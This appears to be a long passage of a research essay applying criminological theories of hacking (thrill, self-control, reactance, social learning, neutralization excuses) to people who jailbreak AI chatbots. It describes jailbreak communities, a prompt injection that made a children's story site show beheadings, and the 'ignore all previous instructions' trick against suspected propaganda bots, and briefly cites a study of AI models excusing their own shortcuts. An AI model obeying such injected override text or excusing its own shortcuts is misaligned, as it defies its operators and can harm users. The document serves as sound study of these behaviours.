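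A different explanation is that breaking the rule is itself exciting. The sociologist Jack Katz made the classic case for this in *Seductions of Crime* (1988), complaining that criminologists studied offenders' backgrounds and neglected what committing a crime feels like. He used the term "sneaky thrills" for shoplifting, vandalism and joyriding by young people who often had no use for what they took.

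In Katz's account, a sneaky thrill begins when an object seems to invite the person to take it. The person then has to look normal in front of people who might catch them, such as a shop assistant, even though they don't feel normal. If they get away with it, they feel a rush of elation.

In *The seductions of cybercrime*, Goldsmith and Wall (2022) apply Katz's ideas to digital piracy, illegal pornography and hacking, and combine them with the idea of affordances, the features of a technology that make some actions easy or inviting. They argue that the internet's features can prompt young people to break rules as well as allow them to. They also describe a "digital drift", in which these features help young people slide into delinquency online. In remarks published by Flinders University, Goldsmith compared the internet to a "seductive swamp" that is easy to enter and hard to leave, but added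 that not every motive for transgression shows a deep commitment to crime. Their framework is theoretical and doesn't measure how many young hackers feel any thrill.

Katz's sequence fits jailbreaking poorly because the middle part, keeping a straight face in front of the shop assistant, is missing. The company may check the conversation, but the user doesn't have to act innocent and usually has little to lose. The sequence may not fit young hackers well either. According to the National Crime Agency, they tend to believe that the police aren't interested in what they do, and people who see no danger can't get much of a thrill from escaping it. The enthusiasts describe something closer to the pleasure of a puzzle.

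The part about affordances fits much better. Chatbots reply quickly and tend to answer the same request slightly differently each time, so a failed attempt never looks quite final. Somebody who only meant to try once could still be there an hour later, as one of the enthusiasts described. Weulen Kranenbarg and Gonzalez-Garcia's findings on the Dutch students may be related, since signs of compulsive computer use were associated with technical hacking but not with using or writing attack tools. They suggest that breaking in takes long stretches of trial and error, which some hackers enjoy for its own sake, while a booter is a quick means to an end.

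### Low self-control

Criminologists' favourite explanation for teenage hacking is low self-control. It comes from the general theory of crime, in which Michael Gottfredson and Travis Hirschi argued in 1990 that people offend because they act on impulse, like risk and don't think far ahead. Most crimes are easy and bring immediate rewards, which suits such people. *Exploring the Role of Self-Control Across Distinct Patterns of Cyber-Deviance* points to a growing body of research in which low self-control plays much the same role online as offline.

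The agreement on low self-control as an explanation for teenage hacking is weaker than it looks. *Primary drivers for teenagers' illegal hacking* (Savka, 2025), a review in a student journal, found ten recent studies, eight of which approached the question through low self-control. But five of the ten used the same international survey, conducted from 2005 to 2007, before most teenagers had a smartphone. One team that analysed that survey with machine learning found that self-control mattered little.

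Weulen Kranenbarg and Gonzalez-Garcia plausibly suggest that the results are mixed because "hacking" covers very different acts. They split the students' offences into three types: technical hacking, using or writing attack tools, and misusing access, such as by copying or changing data once inside a system. Low self-control was significantly linked only to misusing access. One extra point on the low self-control scale, where scores ran from 1.3 to 4.9, went with about 54% higher odds of this offence. Their explanation is that some people break in to learn how and then can't resist what they find. Weulen Kranenbarg's survey of adults fits with this, since offenders who had not been victims themselves committed the more technically sophisticated crimes and had relatively high self-control.

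Nobody seems to have measured self-control in jailbreakers, so this is a guess. Rewording a request takes a few seconds, which should suit impulsive people better than working on a model for several evenings. If the Dutch pattern carries over, self-control would predict little about who gets past a refusal and rather more about what they do next, such as whether someone who gets a chatbot to write a cruel message about a classmate deletes it or sends it. Researchers could easily test the first prediction by adding a standard self-control questionnaire to a survey like Grosse and Ebert's.

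### Reactance

The last of these motives depends on the refusal itself. The psychologist Jack Brehm introduced the theory of reactance in 1966. When people believe they have a freedom and somebody threatens it, they want to restore it, and the forbidden option becomes more attractive. The effect should be strongest when the freedom matters to them and the ban seems unjustified.

The evidence for reactance among young hackers is thin. Some do attack the controls set by schools and parents, but a 14-year-old who gets past the school's filter may simply want to play a game at lunchtime. Savka, drawing on a work from 1999, warns that relying on defences alone provokes teenagers into delinquency, but this isn't among the six themes that the review found in its ten studies. In the Dutch survey, students whose parents set and enforced more rules were *less* likely to report technical hacking, and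 rules at school made no significant difference. This counts against the idea that rules drive young people to hack, but it doesn't rule reactance out, because strict parents may also leave their children less time and opportunity. Gamers who don't know that booters are illegal also can't be reacting against the law.

Reactance seems to fit jailbreaking much better than hacking. Someone who breaks a computer crime law has usually not been refused anything directly, whereas a chatbot turns down a particular user's request within seconds, sometimes with a short lecture. Many users also think they were entitled to the answer. The UK survey respondent who insisted on having done "nothing wrong" is close to a textbook example of reactance.

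But apparent reactance might just be persistence. People also reword a search that returns nothing useful, even though nothing has been forbidden. Grosse and Ebert didn't ask whether the refusal made people want the output more, so their figures can't separate the two explanations. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same request and having the chatbot tell one group that it isn't able to help and the other that it isn't allowed to. If the second group tried harder, and especially if people who had no use for the output did so, that would be good evidence for reactance. For now, reactance is a reasonable hypothesis about jailbreakers, but there is almost no data to support it.

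### Users whom these motives leave out

Some jailbreakers only want an answer. Someone who needs help finishing a gory chapter, for example, doesn't enjoy getting past a refusal and would rather not have to. The research on hackers explains little about these users, because its main finding is that people enjoy hacking itself.

Aiken and colleagues emphasize the rise in impulsivity and risk-taking during the teenage years, but this can't explain the behavior of the adults in the UK survey or the interviews. Curiosity could still explain it, because the Dutch offenders who named curiosity as their main motive were also adults. If anything, this suggests that researchers should compare jailbreakers with adult hackers first and treat teenage hackers as a special case.

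People who attack models for a living do it with permission and for a salary, but the work may still affect their behavior. In Weulen Kranenbarg's analysis of Dutch records from 2000 to 2012, having a job generally made offenders less likely to commit computer crimes, but a job in IT made them more likely to, presumably because it gave them opportunities. The National Crime Agency likewise describes people who drift into computer crime by using access and skills from their work. It is unknown whether professional testers also jailbreak other companies' models in their free time, though this would be harmless in most cases.

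The Dutch offenders rarely mentioned money, and none of the studies in Savka's review examined it as a motive, so we can learn little from this research about jailbreakers who sell their methods or use them for fraud. In its 2017 assessment, quoted by Out-Law News, the British agency warned that ready-made tools might attract unskilled offenders who are "purely" after financial gain. Ready-made jailbreaks could do the same, because people can copy them without skill or curiosity about how they work.

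## What part do status and community play?

Few of the Dutch offenders in Weulen Kranenbarg's survey said they hacked to impress anyone, while the British police listed proving oneself to peers among the main motives. Both could be right, because people don't like admitting that they show off, and a hacker can learn a lot from other hackers without caring much what they think. Whether people learn to break rules from others is therefore a separate question from whether they break rules to be admired.

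### Social learning theory

The American criminologist Ronald Akers developed social learning theory from the 1960s onwards. He built on the work of Edwin Sutherland, who had argued that people learn crime much as they learn anything else, from those around them. Akers's theory has four parts:

- Differential association is contact with people who break a rule or approve of breaking it, weighed against contact with people who don't.
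- Definitions are the attitudes a person picks up about whether an act is right, wrong or excusable.
- Differential reinforcement is the balance of rewards and punishments that follow the act, or that the person expects to follow.
- Imitation is copying what others do. It matters most at the start.

A 14-year-old might make friends on a forum where people swap pirated software. The others say that careless companies deserve what they get, and the newcomer comes to agree, follows somebody's tutorial and gets compliments on the result. The compliments make a second attempt more likely and keep the newcomer on the forum, where there is more to learn. Status plays a part only at the end of this example, as one kind of reinforcement. A pirated game is another, and the newcomer would enjoy it just as much if nobody else knew about it.

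The most detailed evidence here on how hackers learn from each other comes from an old doctoral dissertation, *Hacks, Cracks, and Crime* (Holt, 2005). Holt analysed posts from six hacker forums, interviewed 13 hackers and observed Defcon, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. The dissertation examines hackers' subculture and how they organise themselves rather than directly testing Akers's theory, but much of it is relevant. Ten of the 13 interviewees had friends who hacked, usually only a few, and 84% went to friends or associates for help. One had learned most of their techniques from online friends in the same city, whom they never met because public transport was bad and, at 14, they couldn't borrow a car.

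These accounts fit the theory, but they also fit the simpler explanation that people already interested in hacking look for others who share the interest. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) has more data but the same problem. It examines an online community that makes and trades AI-generated sexual images of real people without their consent. Some members act as "educators" who help others learn to make the images. Of the 172 named users who posted such images, 71 (41%) had started in another role, and contact with educators was associated with some users later becoming makers. But someone who had already decided to make these images would naturally go to an educator, so the association doesn't show that educators changed anyone's mind.

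There seems to be no comparable study of jailbreakers. Imitation is probably the part of the theory that fits them best, since a person can copy a prompt from a public page and paste it into a chatbot without speaking to anyone. In that case, association is little more than reading, a much weaker tie than the friendships Sutherland and Akers mainly had in mind.

### How hackers earn respect

On the forums Holt studied, people gained respect by sharing good information. One user posted a tutorial on how to tell whether your computer has been hacked, and others praised it for using a familiar program in a way they hadn't thought of. Another user's tutorial contained mistakes, and readers made fun of it. One of them suspected that the author had written it "to earn himself respect, rather than to educate someone else". Apparently sharing earned hackers respect unless they seemed to be doing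 it for that reason. If that norm is common, we shouldn't expect hackers to tell researchers that they do it for status.

Skill and effort also mattered. Forum users ranked people with labels ranging from "elite" (often spelled "1337") down to "noob", "lamer" and "script kiddie", which means someone who runs other people's tools without understanding them. A user who asked for a ready-to-run version of an attack program was in effect told to read a book. People who showed that they had already tried something got more useful answers.

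Defcon made status much more visible. The winners of some contests received a black badge, which gave them free admission for life and which nobody could buy. At a party, Holt watched people crowd round someone wearing one and bring them drinks as the winner told the story of how they had earned it. Defcon attendees also gave several standing ovations to a team of two 18-year-olds and a 19-year-old who had set a world distance record for receiving a signal between two homemade antennas, partly, according to Holt, because the team was so young. This kind of recognition could easily appeal to a teenager whose school doesn't reward such skills.

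The interviews give less support to the idea that hackers are after status. Most interviewees gave no sign that sharing information had benefited them socially, and talked about forums mainly as places to find things out. The exception was an interviewee who used the name Dark Oz and helped the operators of bulletin boards (an early kind of online forum) with technical problems. In return, the operators gave Dark Oz administrator's access. Other people then started asking for help, and Dark Oz recalled, "I moved up the social ladder". Even here, the reward was partly practical, because access to more boards meant access to more software.

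Holt also found that hackers mostly hack alone and that their online relationships tend to be shallow. One interviewee described the hackers they had met online as solitary people "you see in passing then you don't ever hear from them again". It's hard to build much of a reputation among people who have so little contact with each other.

Hackers who do want recognition have to tell people about their break-ins, but doing so creates evidence of a crime, as Tim Jordan and Paul Taylor described in *A Sociology of Hackers* (1998). The printed programme for the Defcon that Holt attended advertised public contests and included notes on avoiding detection by the police.

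A pseudonym lets a hacker become famous while hiding their identity. However, the police can follow a well-known name as easily as admirers can, and hackers can't always keep the same name across forums. One user in Holt's data, known elsewhere as HackHell, had to post as UltramegaChicken on a new forum because someone there was already using HackHell.

This conflict should be much milder for jailbreakers, who usually risk an account rather than a criminal record. They can also prove their skill more easily. A hacker who claims to have broken into a company has to show something taken from inside it, whereas anyone can test a published jailbreak by pasting it into the chatbot. The main drawback of publishing is that the developer can also read the post and fix the weakness. So if status is a strong motive, jailbreakers should show off more openly than hackers did.

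### Where jailbreakers gather

The most thorough count of jailbreaking communities covers only their first year. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023, drawing on three Reddit forums, six Discord servers (group chats), three websites and two existing datasets. They found 1,405 jailbreak prompts, and 803 user accounts that had shared at least one. The paper's 131 "jailbreak communities" are clusters of prompts with similar wording, not groups of people.

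Jailbreaking communities have since grown a great deal. The Reddit forum r/ChatGPTJailbreak had about 13,500 members in 2023. It had over 229,000 when Reddit banned it in December 2025, according to PiunikaWeb. The Discord community BASI has 40,000 members, according to *Jailbreaking AGI*, Latent Space's notes to a podcast interview with two leading BASI members. Adding these figures wouldn't give the number of jailbreakers, because some people belong to both groups and anyone can join with one click without ever jailbreaking a model.

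A small core of enthusiasts contributed only a minority of the jailbreak prompts in the 2023 data. Shen and colleagues identified 28 accounts that had been sharing jailbreaks for more than 100 days. These accounts averaged nine prompts each, or about 250 in total, which is 18% of all the prompts. The most active account shared 36. Another 632 accounts shared a jailbreak only once, and together they contributed about 45% of the prompts. One exception was the Discord server Spreadsheet Warriors, where three accounts posted all 61 jailbreaks. The core may still have had more influence than its share of the prompts, if others mostly copied from it, but a count of prompts can't show that.

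In the jailbreak data, 632 accounts shared one jailbreak and never another. They might belong to people who wanted applause, didn't get it and gave up, or to people who satisfied their curiosity. We can infer almost nothing about their motives from this pattern, because most people post only once or twice on any forum. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) looked at posts by 89,346 users of the main Reddit forum about ChatGPT, where people discuss all kinds of topics, and found an average of 1.53 posts per user and a median of one. The accounts in the jailbreak data shared an average of about 1.65 jailbreaks each, leaving out the sources that don't record accounts. On Holt's six hacker forums, 714 of 911 users (78%) posted fewer than three times.

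Jailbreaking communities have ways of giving credit. JailbreakChat, a website that stopped updating in May 2023, let visitors vote on how well each prompt worked. Contests such as HackAPrompt, like those at Defcon, give people a legal way to prove themselves against others. Many enthusiasts mentioned such credit to Inie and colleagues. This evidence doesn't show how many people would stop jailbreaking if the credit disappeared.

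### Pliny the Liberator

The best-known jailbreaker goes by the pseudonyms Pliny the Liberator and Pliny the Prompter. The technology news site VentureBeat interviewed Pliny in May 2024, just after OpenAI released GPT-4o. The model came out at about 10:30 a.m. Pacific time, and Pliny had posted a jailbreak for it by 2:29 p.m. that day. One would expect that speed from somebody competing to be first, but also from somebody very keen to try the new model.

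Pliny's own explanation begins with reactance, the urge to resist restrictions: "I intensely dislike when I'm told I can't do something." Pliny also described each new jailbreak as a "personal victory" over the developers' researchers and resources, and hoped to convince people that safeguards are mostly futile. Beating a large company is a kind of status, but it doesn't require an audience.

BASI's early history seems to reverse the usual order in social learning theory, in which the group teaches its members what to do. Pliny told VentureBeat that the group began with a handful of Twitter friends who had found Pliny through early posts about attacks on models, and who then set each other challenges. So Pliny was jailbreaking before the friends came along, apparently with no earlier experience of jailbreaking anything else. (The dates don't quite fit. According to the article, Pliny founded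 the group in May 2023, but Pliny claimed to have started jailbreaking about nine months before the interview, which would be around August.) People who joined later may well have learned from the group in the usual way.

Pliny also belongs to BT6, a collective of 28 people that vets its members for skill and integrity. According to the Latent Space podcast notes, the group insists on publishing its data, and Pliny sat out an Anthropic challenge with a $30,000 bounty after demanding that the data be open. Someone who wanted status would have a reason to do this, because people outside a company don't see private reports to it, but so would someone who sincerely believes that safety research should be public. The notes are openly admiring, so they are unlikely to mention less flattering motives.

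The podcast disguised both guests' voices. If Pliny wants fame, it is for a pseudonym that Pliny's neighbours presumably don't know about. The pseudonym has had some practical value, though, since Pliny was already doing paid contract work in 2024 that included red teaming.

Pliny is a poor basis for a theory of jailbreakers, because journalists interview the people who publish, and those people are the most likely to care about an audience.

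### Most jailbreakers probably have no audience

A person who gets past a model's refusal and tells nobody gains no status from it. There are good reasons to think that most jailbreakers tell nobody, although no one has surveyed them about it.

An estimated one in ten UK adults, or about five million people, were jailbreakers in mid-2024, according to Grosse and Ebert's survey. A year and a half later, the banned Reddit forum had 229,000 members worldwide. Even if all of them had been British, they would have made up less than 5% of the UK's jailbreakers.

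Most members of these forums don't post jailbreaks either. In the 2023 data, 183 accounts shared jailbreaks on r/ChatGPTJailbreak, or about 1.4% of its members at the time. The real share was probably higher, because Shen and colleagues could only extract prompts posted in a standard format. Members can also earn some recognition by commenting on other people's posts. But the share who post jailbreaks or comment would have to be many times higher than 1.4% to include most members.

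The weak point in this argument is that an audience doesn't have to be online. Somebody who gets a chatbot to write a filthy limerick about their boss may well show it to a colleague. This matters most for teenagers, who could impress a class by passing a phone around without leaving a trace on a forum. Grosse and Ebert didn't include status among the motives people could choose, and some who chose entertainment may have been entertaining their friends.

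Even so, status seems a poor explanation of why most people jailbreak. Annoyed users just want the answer. Status more plausibly explains why some hobbyists publish their findings, put in long hours and hurry to be first. It could also explain why they continue after the novelty has worn off, but the appeal of the puzzle itself is a serious alternative explanation. *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts* (Metz, 2023) compares jailbreaking to a video game, which could support either view, since some people play for a place in the rankings and others play alone for years.

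Learning from others probably affects far more people than status does. The other 98% or so of the forum's members could read and copy prompts without posting any, and so could people who never joined. A community can therefore make jailbreaking easier for many people even if only a few of them care what its members think.

### How to tell status from curiosity

The most direct test of whether status drives jailbreakers would be to hide a jailbreaking contest's rankings from a random half of the entrants and compare how long each group keeps trying. Entrants who can't see the rankings or appear in them should give up sooner if status drives them, but the difference should be small if they are driven by curiosity. Contest entrants are presumably more competitive than most users, so the result would be an upper limit on how much status matters to everyone else.

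Researchers could also look at what people do after someone publishes the first jailbreak for a new model. People who wanted to be first would probably move on to a different model or a harder target, while curious people would have less reason to stop, because they still don't know how the model will respond to their own ideas. This test isn't perfect either, because seeing the solution can spoil the puzzle for a curious person.

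If praise reinforces posting, people whose first post gets a warm reception should be more likely to post again, which researchers could check with existing forum data. But better posts get more praise and probably come from more committed people. Researchers could partly correct for this by comparing posts of similar quality that happened to get different amounts of attention, for example because of the time of day they were posted.

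Reddit's ban was a natural experiment because a large community lost its meeting place without warning. AI companies could check their logs to see whether jailbreak attempts fell in the following weeks. A fall alone would show that the forum mattered, but not why, because its members lost both their supply of prompts and their audience. Looking separately at users who wrote their own prompts would be more informative, since they didn't need the forum's supply. If they stopped too, the loss of an audience would be a more likely explanation, unless they had found another one on Discord.

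A survey would be much cheaper than any of these. A new version of Grosse and Ebert's questionnaire could ask whether people showed the result to anyone, and to whom. Asking about behaviour would probably work better than adding "to impress others" to the list of motives, given how hackers treat people who seem to want respect.

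## How do hackers and jailbreakers justify what they do?

According to social learning theory, one thing hackers learn from each other is when it is excusable to break a rule. The sociologists Sykes and Matza (1957) described such excuses in *Techniques of Neutralization*. They were writing about juvenile delinquents in general, but criminologists have since applied their theory to hackers.

### Sykes and Matza's theory

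In the 1950s, many sociologists thought that delinquents belonged to a subculture whose values were those of respectable society turned upside down. On this view, a boy who steals thinks that stealing is right. Sykes and Matza gave four reasons to doubt it. Many delinquents feel guilt or shame when someone catches them. They often admire honest people. They distinguish between people they may harm and people they may not, with rules such as "don't steal from friends". And they depend on parents and other adults who disapprove of crime, so they can't simply ignore that disapproval. (Sykes and Matza admitted that much of the evidence on guilt was clinical or impressionistic.)

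But if delinquents accept the rules, why do they break them? Sykes and Matza's answer was that nearly all rules have exceptions. Killing is wrong, but not in combat, and the criminal law itself recognises defences such as necessity and self-defence. Delinquents stretch these exceptions to cover cases that the law and most other people would not. The excuse comes before the act and weakens guilt and disapproval enough for the person to go ahead, while still thinking of themselves as decent. Sykes and Matza described five of these techniques of neutralization:

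- Denial of responsibility: it was an accident, or bad friends and unloving parents are to blame.
- Denial of injury: nobody really got hurt. Vandalism is just mischief, and stealing a car is borrowing it.
- Denial of the victim: the victim deserved it, like a teacher who marks unfairly. This also covers victims who are absent, unknown or abstract, so that the offender barely thinks of them.
- Condemnation of the condemners: the people who object are corrupt, spiteful or hypocritical.
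- Appeal to higher loyalties: the offender did it for someone else. Sykes and Matza had friends, siblings and gangs in mind, but researchers who study hackers also count causes such as freedom of information.

Later researchers described more justifications. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) tests whether AI models justify their own shortcuts as human offenders do. The later justifications it mentions are postponement, which means putting off moral worries, and the defence of necessity.

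Neutralization theory applies only to people who accept the rule they are breaking. Someone who sees nothing wrong with an act has no guilt to neutralize, although they may still need an excuse to give the police.

### Hackers' excuses

Hutchings and Clayton (2016), in *Exploring the provision of online booter services*, describe two earlier studies that reached nearly opposite conclusions. Orly Turgeman-Goldschmidt, who interviewed Israeli hackers, found every technique except denial of responsibility. The hackers argued, for example, that downloading information is copying, not stealing, and that they were attacking enemies such as Nazis and Microsoft. Sascha Walkley, who used public sources, thought that denial of responsibility had the strongest support, partly because some defendants had told courts that they were addicted to the internet. Defendants facing prison have an obvious reason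 to say this, so the findings may differ because people justify themselves differently in court than in an interview.

In *Hacking and Fraud*, Hutchings sided with Turgeman-Goldschmidt. The study used 54 court cases and interviews with 15 Australian police officers and seven offenders. All seven offenders had hacked, and two had also committed fraud. The most prominent technique was denial of the victim. A 49-year-old former hacker said that if you were "too stupid to secure your information", you didn't deserve to look after it. Police said offenders also argued that banks would refund anyone who lost money.

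These offenders refused to attack some people, which is the best evidence that they accepted the rules. One, aged 22, would not have used the card details of a deaf person who had just suffered several bereavements, explaining that "there's at least a little bit of honour to it". Someone who saw nothing wrong with theft would have no reason to make an exception. Some of the restraint was only caution, though. Officers thought hackers avoided military sites and Russian gangs out of fear. One officer also said that members of organised crime groups didn't look for justification because it was a business to them, so the theory probably explains little about them.

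This evidence has two problems. The offenders were adults, with an average age of about 30, and several of the excuses are second-hand. For example, a police officer described hackers as claiming that they only broke in to "show the world" that a company should be more secure.

The criminologist Majid Yar goes further and suggests that the motives hackers give, including curiosity, the free exchange of information and the wish to improve security, may themselves be neutralizations. If so, some of the evidence that hackers act out of curiosity is really evidence of how they excuse themselves. Curiosity could also be both a motive and an excuse, since a person can be curious about a server and then use that curiosity to excuse breaking into it.

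### Booters as "stress testing"

The best evidence on younger offenders comes from Hutchings and Clayton's survey of people who run booters. In the summer of 2014 they found 63 booter websites and sent invitations to 51. Thirteen people answered, two of whom apparently ran the same site. Nine of the ten who gave their age were between 16 and 24.

Eight of the 13 operators said their main motivation was network testing. Companies sometimes flood their own servers with traffic to see how much they can handle, and many booters call themselves "stressers" for this reason. Hutchings and Clayton classify the claim as an appeal to higher loyalties, because the operators presented their business as a way to make networks safer. Six operators mentioned money, and one of them wrote, "Well lets be real, My primary motivations is money."

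The claim about testing is hard to believe as a description of the business. The operators didn't advertise their sites for testing, and they readily acknowledged that customers used them to attack other people. But they still made moral distinctions. On a scale from 1 (totally inappropriate) to 10 (totally appropriate), they gave selling the service to anyone who wanted it an average of 7.75, and attacks on particular targets, such as game servers or individual internet users, averages between 4 and 5. Nine out of ten thought that selling the service should be legal, while four of the eight who answered thought that using it against individuals or organisations should not be.

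So these operators tended to approve of selling attacks more than of the attacks themselves, which makes sense if they blame the customer. One said, "It's not for me to decide whether they are attacking something illegally". This may also explain why Turgeman-Goldschmidt and Hutchings saw so little denial of responsibility in their interviews, since a hacker who breaks into a system alone has no customer to blame. If that is right, people who sell jailbreaks should deny responsibility more often than people who use their own, but nobody seems to have asked them.

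The numbers are very small, and how an excuse is classified depends a lot on who classifies it. Hutchings and Clayton call denial of responsibility the most common technique, but they also count the claim about testing, which eight operators made, as an appeal to higher loyalties. One operator said he kept logs and would hand them to the police if a customer broke the law. Hutchings and Clayton classify this as denial of injury, although it looks at least as much like blaming the customer.

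### Do the excuses come before the act?

A website operator who tells a researcher that he was only testing networks may have believed this when he set up the site, or he may have thought of it when the researcher asked. Hutchings and Clayton questioned each operator only once, so they couldn't tell whether the excuse came before the site or after it, and they suspect that some operators took part in the study to defend themselves. One operator's account suggests that the excuse came later. He wrote that at first he and a friend had nothing on the site saying that attacks on other people's networks weren't allowed. Over time, while handling complaints about abuse, he added notices telling customers to test only with the owner's permission.

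Maruna and Copes (2005), in *What Have We Learned From Five Decades of Neutralization Research?*, think this is a problem for the whole theory. They found only mixed support for the theory, partly, they argue, because researchers have used it to explain why people start offending. They ask, "How can one neutralize something before they have done it?" In their view, neutralization better explains why people continue or stop offending.

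Whether excuses come before or after an offence seems to matter less than Maruna and Copes suggest, since people often excuse things in advance. Someone on a diet, for example, can decide on the way to a party that birthdays don't count. The order also matters less when people do something repeatedly, because an excuse for the last time can serve as an excuse for the next. But finding out whether excuses actually lead people to offend requires following the same people over several years.

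Two such studies from 2014 give different answers. *Rationalizing Delinquency* used data on 626 participants in the New Hampshire Youth Study to test whether attitudes predicted later behaviour better than behaviour predicted later attitudes. Attitudes had some effect on behaviour, but behaviour had a much larger effect on attitudes. This suggests that most young people who approve of breaking a rule approve because they have already broken it.

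Topalli, Higgins and Copes (2014), in *Causal Model of Neutralization Acceptance and Delinquency*, used data on American juveniles from a gang-prevention programme. Between the ages of 12 and 16, the juveniles fell into four stable groups, and the groups that accepted more excuses also offended more. A statistical model indicated that neutralization caused delinquency, a notable result because Copes had co-written the sceptical review nine years earlier.

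The two studies may not have measured the same thing. An attitude in favour of delinquency could include thinking that shoplifting is fine, which isn't an excuse in Sykes and Matza's sense. In Topalli and colleagues' study, if the groups barely change relative to each other for four years, a lasting difference between them, such as impulsiveness or their friends, could explain both the excuses and the offences. It seems likely that excuses encourage some offending, but less than Sykes and Matza thought. Neither study was about hacking.

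No study seems to have followed jailbreakers over time. Most people probably don't prepare an excuse before their first attempt, especially if they see nothing wrong with it. Excuses seem more likely to matter to someone deciding whether to continue, or whether to ask for something they think they shouldn't have. Researchers could test this quite cheaply by having a chatbot refuse a slightly dubious request, showing half of the participants a remark such as "you can find this in any library", and checking whether more people in that half try again.

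### Jailbreakers' excuses

Jailbreakers may not need excuses. Sykes and Matza's delinquents faced disapproval from parents, teachers and the police, but people who jailbreak chatbots meet very little of it. Only one of the 28 enthusiasts Inie and colleagues interviewed described getting negative feedback on their online posts, and it had happened once. The UK survey respondent who insisted on having done "nothing wrong" doesn't seem to have felt guilty, since they were complaining about the chatbot's mistake, not excusing a broken rule.

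Even so, some of what the enthusiasts said fits Sykes and Matza's categories. The clearest examples come from two enthusiasts, so they illustrate the techniques but don't show how common each one is.

One of the two said of getting a chatbot to produce something rude in private, "you're the only person who sees it, who cares, right?" This has the form of a denial of injury, but it also seems true. The same person thought it was wrong to trick a social media bot into insulting other people, because that amounts to trolling them through the bot. Sykes and Matza would recognise this line between acceptable and unacceptable targets, but most people would also draw it if they simply asked who gets hurt.

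This enthusiast also described a website that generated illustrated stories for children. "I didn't attack it myself", they said, but they had explained the attack to somebody who did, and the website began to show pictures of people with their heads cut off. Taken as an excuse, this would be denial of responsibility. It is literally true, but the explanation made the attack possible, and in this case there were children who might have seen the result. (The enthusiast told the story as an example of harm, so they weren't trying to play it down.)

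On another occasion, the same person argued that developers need to know about prompt injection because "there are some applications that you shouldn't build". This appeals to a higher loyalty, the safety of the people who would use those applications. How good the argument is depends on whether developers listen and whether attackers learn more from the warning than developers do.

The other enthusiast said, "I don't think we care if an AI says racist things", arguing that people are either racist or not, and that this is their own problem. This argument denies the injury and makes readers responsible for any harm. It is the weakest of these claims, because people can pick up prejudices from what they read. But the speaker mainly cared about whether a company can stop its AI from doing something when it tries to, and racist output was a convenient test.

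The second enthusiast, who worried about Sam Altman's overconfidence, said of language models that "when faced with a clever opponent, these things will break down immediately". This sounds like condemning the condemners, since Altman's company makes the rules that jailbreakers break. But in Sykes and Matza's account, delinquents attack their critics to change the subject, and this enthusiast didn't change it, because the jailbreak is the evidence for the criticism. The critic who had complained to this enthusiast made a better objection, that publicising jailbreaks encourages other people to try them.

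None of these statements is a denial of the victim. Someone who makes a chatbot swear in private probably doesn't think anyone is a victim, except perhaps the company.

Chat logs would provide far more statements than interviews, but they would be harder to interpret. Users often give a model reasons because they hope to get an answer. A researcher who counted these reasons as neutralizations would be treating an argument aimed at the model as something the user believes.

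### How to tell an excuse from a reason

Sykes and Matza deliberately ignored whether the delinquents' claims were true. They wanted to know how a claim deflects blame, and a true claim can do that as well as a false one. Ignoring the truth of a claim is reasonable when explaining behaviour, but it becomes unfair when people use "neutralization" to mean a bad excuse. Walkley, for example, classified two defendants as denying responsibility because they said a virus or similar program on their computer had done the damage. But the courts had acquitted both of them, which, as Hutchings and Clayton point out, means they had been found not responsible.

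However, a claim has to be true of the particular act it defends, not just true in general. The booter operators were right that companies need to test their servers, but this doesn't justify selling attacks to people who want to knock a rival out of a game.

When jailbreakers say they are exposing a flaw, the most useful evidence of whether they mean it is what they did after finding it. The Amazon researchers who found a way past Fable's safeguards reported it, as we would expect of people who wanted it fixed. Posting a jailbreak in public is more ambiguous, because the developer can read the post but so can everybody else. Failing to report a jailbreak doesn't prove bad intent, because someone who gets a chatbot to write a rude poem may reasonably think it too minor to report.

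What they did with the output also matters. Someone who wants to know whether a model will explain how to make a drug has the answer after a few lines. They don't need to ask for missing details, save the recipe or pass it on, so someone who does any of these probably also had an aim other than exposing the flaw.

If someone told a friend or a company beforehand that they were going to test a model's safeguards, they can't have invented that purpose after getting into trouble, but it may still be an excuse. In Sykes and Matza's theory, excuses come before the act too, and a person can announce a noble purpose in advance because it makes them feel better about what they are going to do.

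The best way to judge such a claim is probably to ask whether the person would have acted differently if it were false. A booter operator who cared about testing would turn away customers who couldn't show that the target was theirs. One operator said he had no way to tell which tests were legal, but he could have asked each customer to first put a particular file on the server, which only someone who controls the server can do.

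The same question helps with two other arguments a jailbreaker might use. One is that the information is all online anyway, which is a form of denial of injury. This is sometimes true, and anyone can check by searching. If it is true, it may be a good reason to think the jailbreak was harmless, but it doesn't explain why the person bothered with the chatbot.

The other argument, which condemns the condemners, is that the company is censoring adults. This is partly true, since Anthropic has said it deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless. A novelist who gets around a refusal in order to finish a violent scene can fairly make this argument. Someone who wants a sexual deepfake of a classmate can make the same argument, but it fails because the company would be right to refuse that request no matter how many others it had refused unnecessarily.

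A company that sees only the conversation can check very little of this. It doesn't know whether the user will report the flaw, and it usually can't see what happens to the output. Even a clear excuse isn't necessarily a bad sign. Maruna and Copes reject the idea that all excuses are bad, and that offenders have to accept complete responsibility to reform.

### Jailbreaking suspected propaganda bots

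Day, Jezierska and Woodgate (2026), in *Ignore All Previous Instructions*, defend one kind of jailbreaking as a way of building peace. Their example starts with a social media account that posts Russian propaganda about the war in Ukraine. A user who suspects that a language model is writing the posts replies in public, telling it to ignore its instructions and provide a recipe for cupcakes. If the account posts a recipe, everyone can see that it is a bot. (This is closer to prompt injection than to ordinary jailbreaking.)

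Day and colleagues argue that people take many hostile posts as a sign that many others share that view. Exposing the bots should correct this impression without suppressing anyone's speech, and social media companies have been slow to remove these accounts themselves.

This defence resembles three of Sykes and Matza's techniques. It appeals to a higher loyalty (peace), treats whoever runs the bot as fair game, and denies injury, since Day and colleagues write that "no harm is done" if the account belongs to a confused human. Yet it does well on most of the tests for a genuine reason. The user acts in public, announces the finding to everyone who might benefit from it, and has no use for the output beyond showing that the account is automated.

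The claims may not be true. Day and colleagues acknowledge that the screenshot of the cupcake exchange is unverified, and they leave it to future research to test whether the method works. A human could post a recipe as a joke. A bot that ignores the trick might seem more human than before, which Day and colleagues accept could mislead people. They also seem too relaxed about mistaking people for bots. Someone who sincerely holds an unpopular view about a war is unlikely to be calmed when a stranger publicly treats them as a Russian bot.

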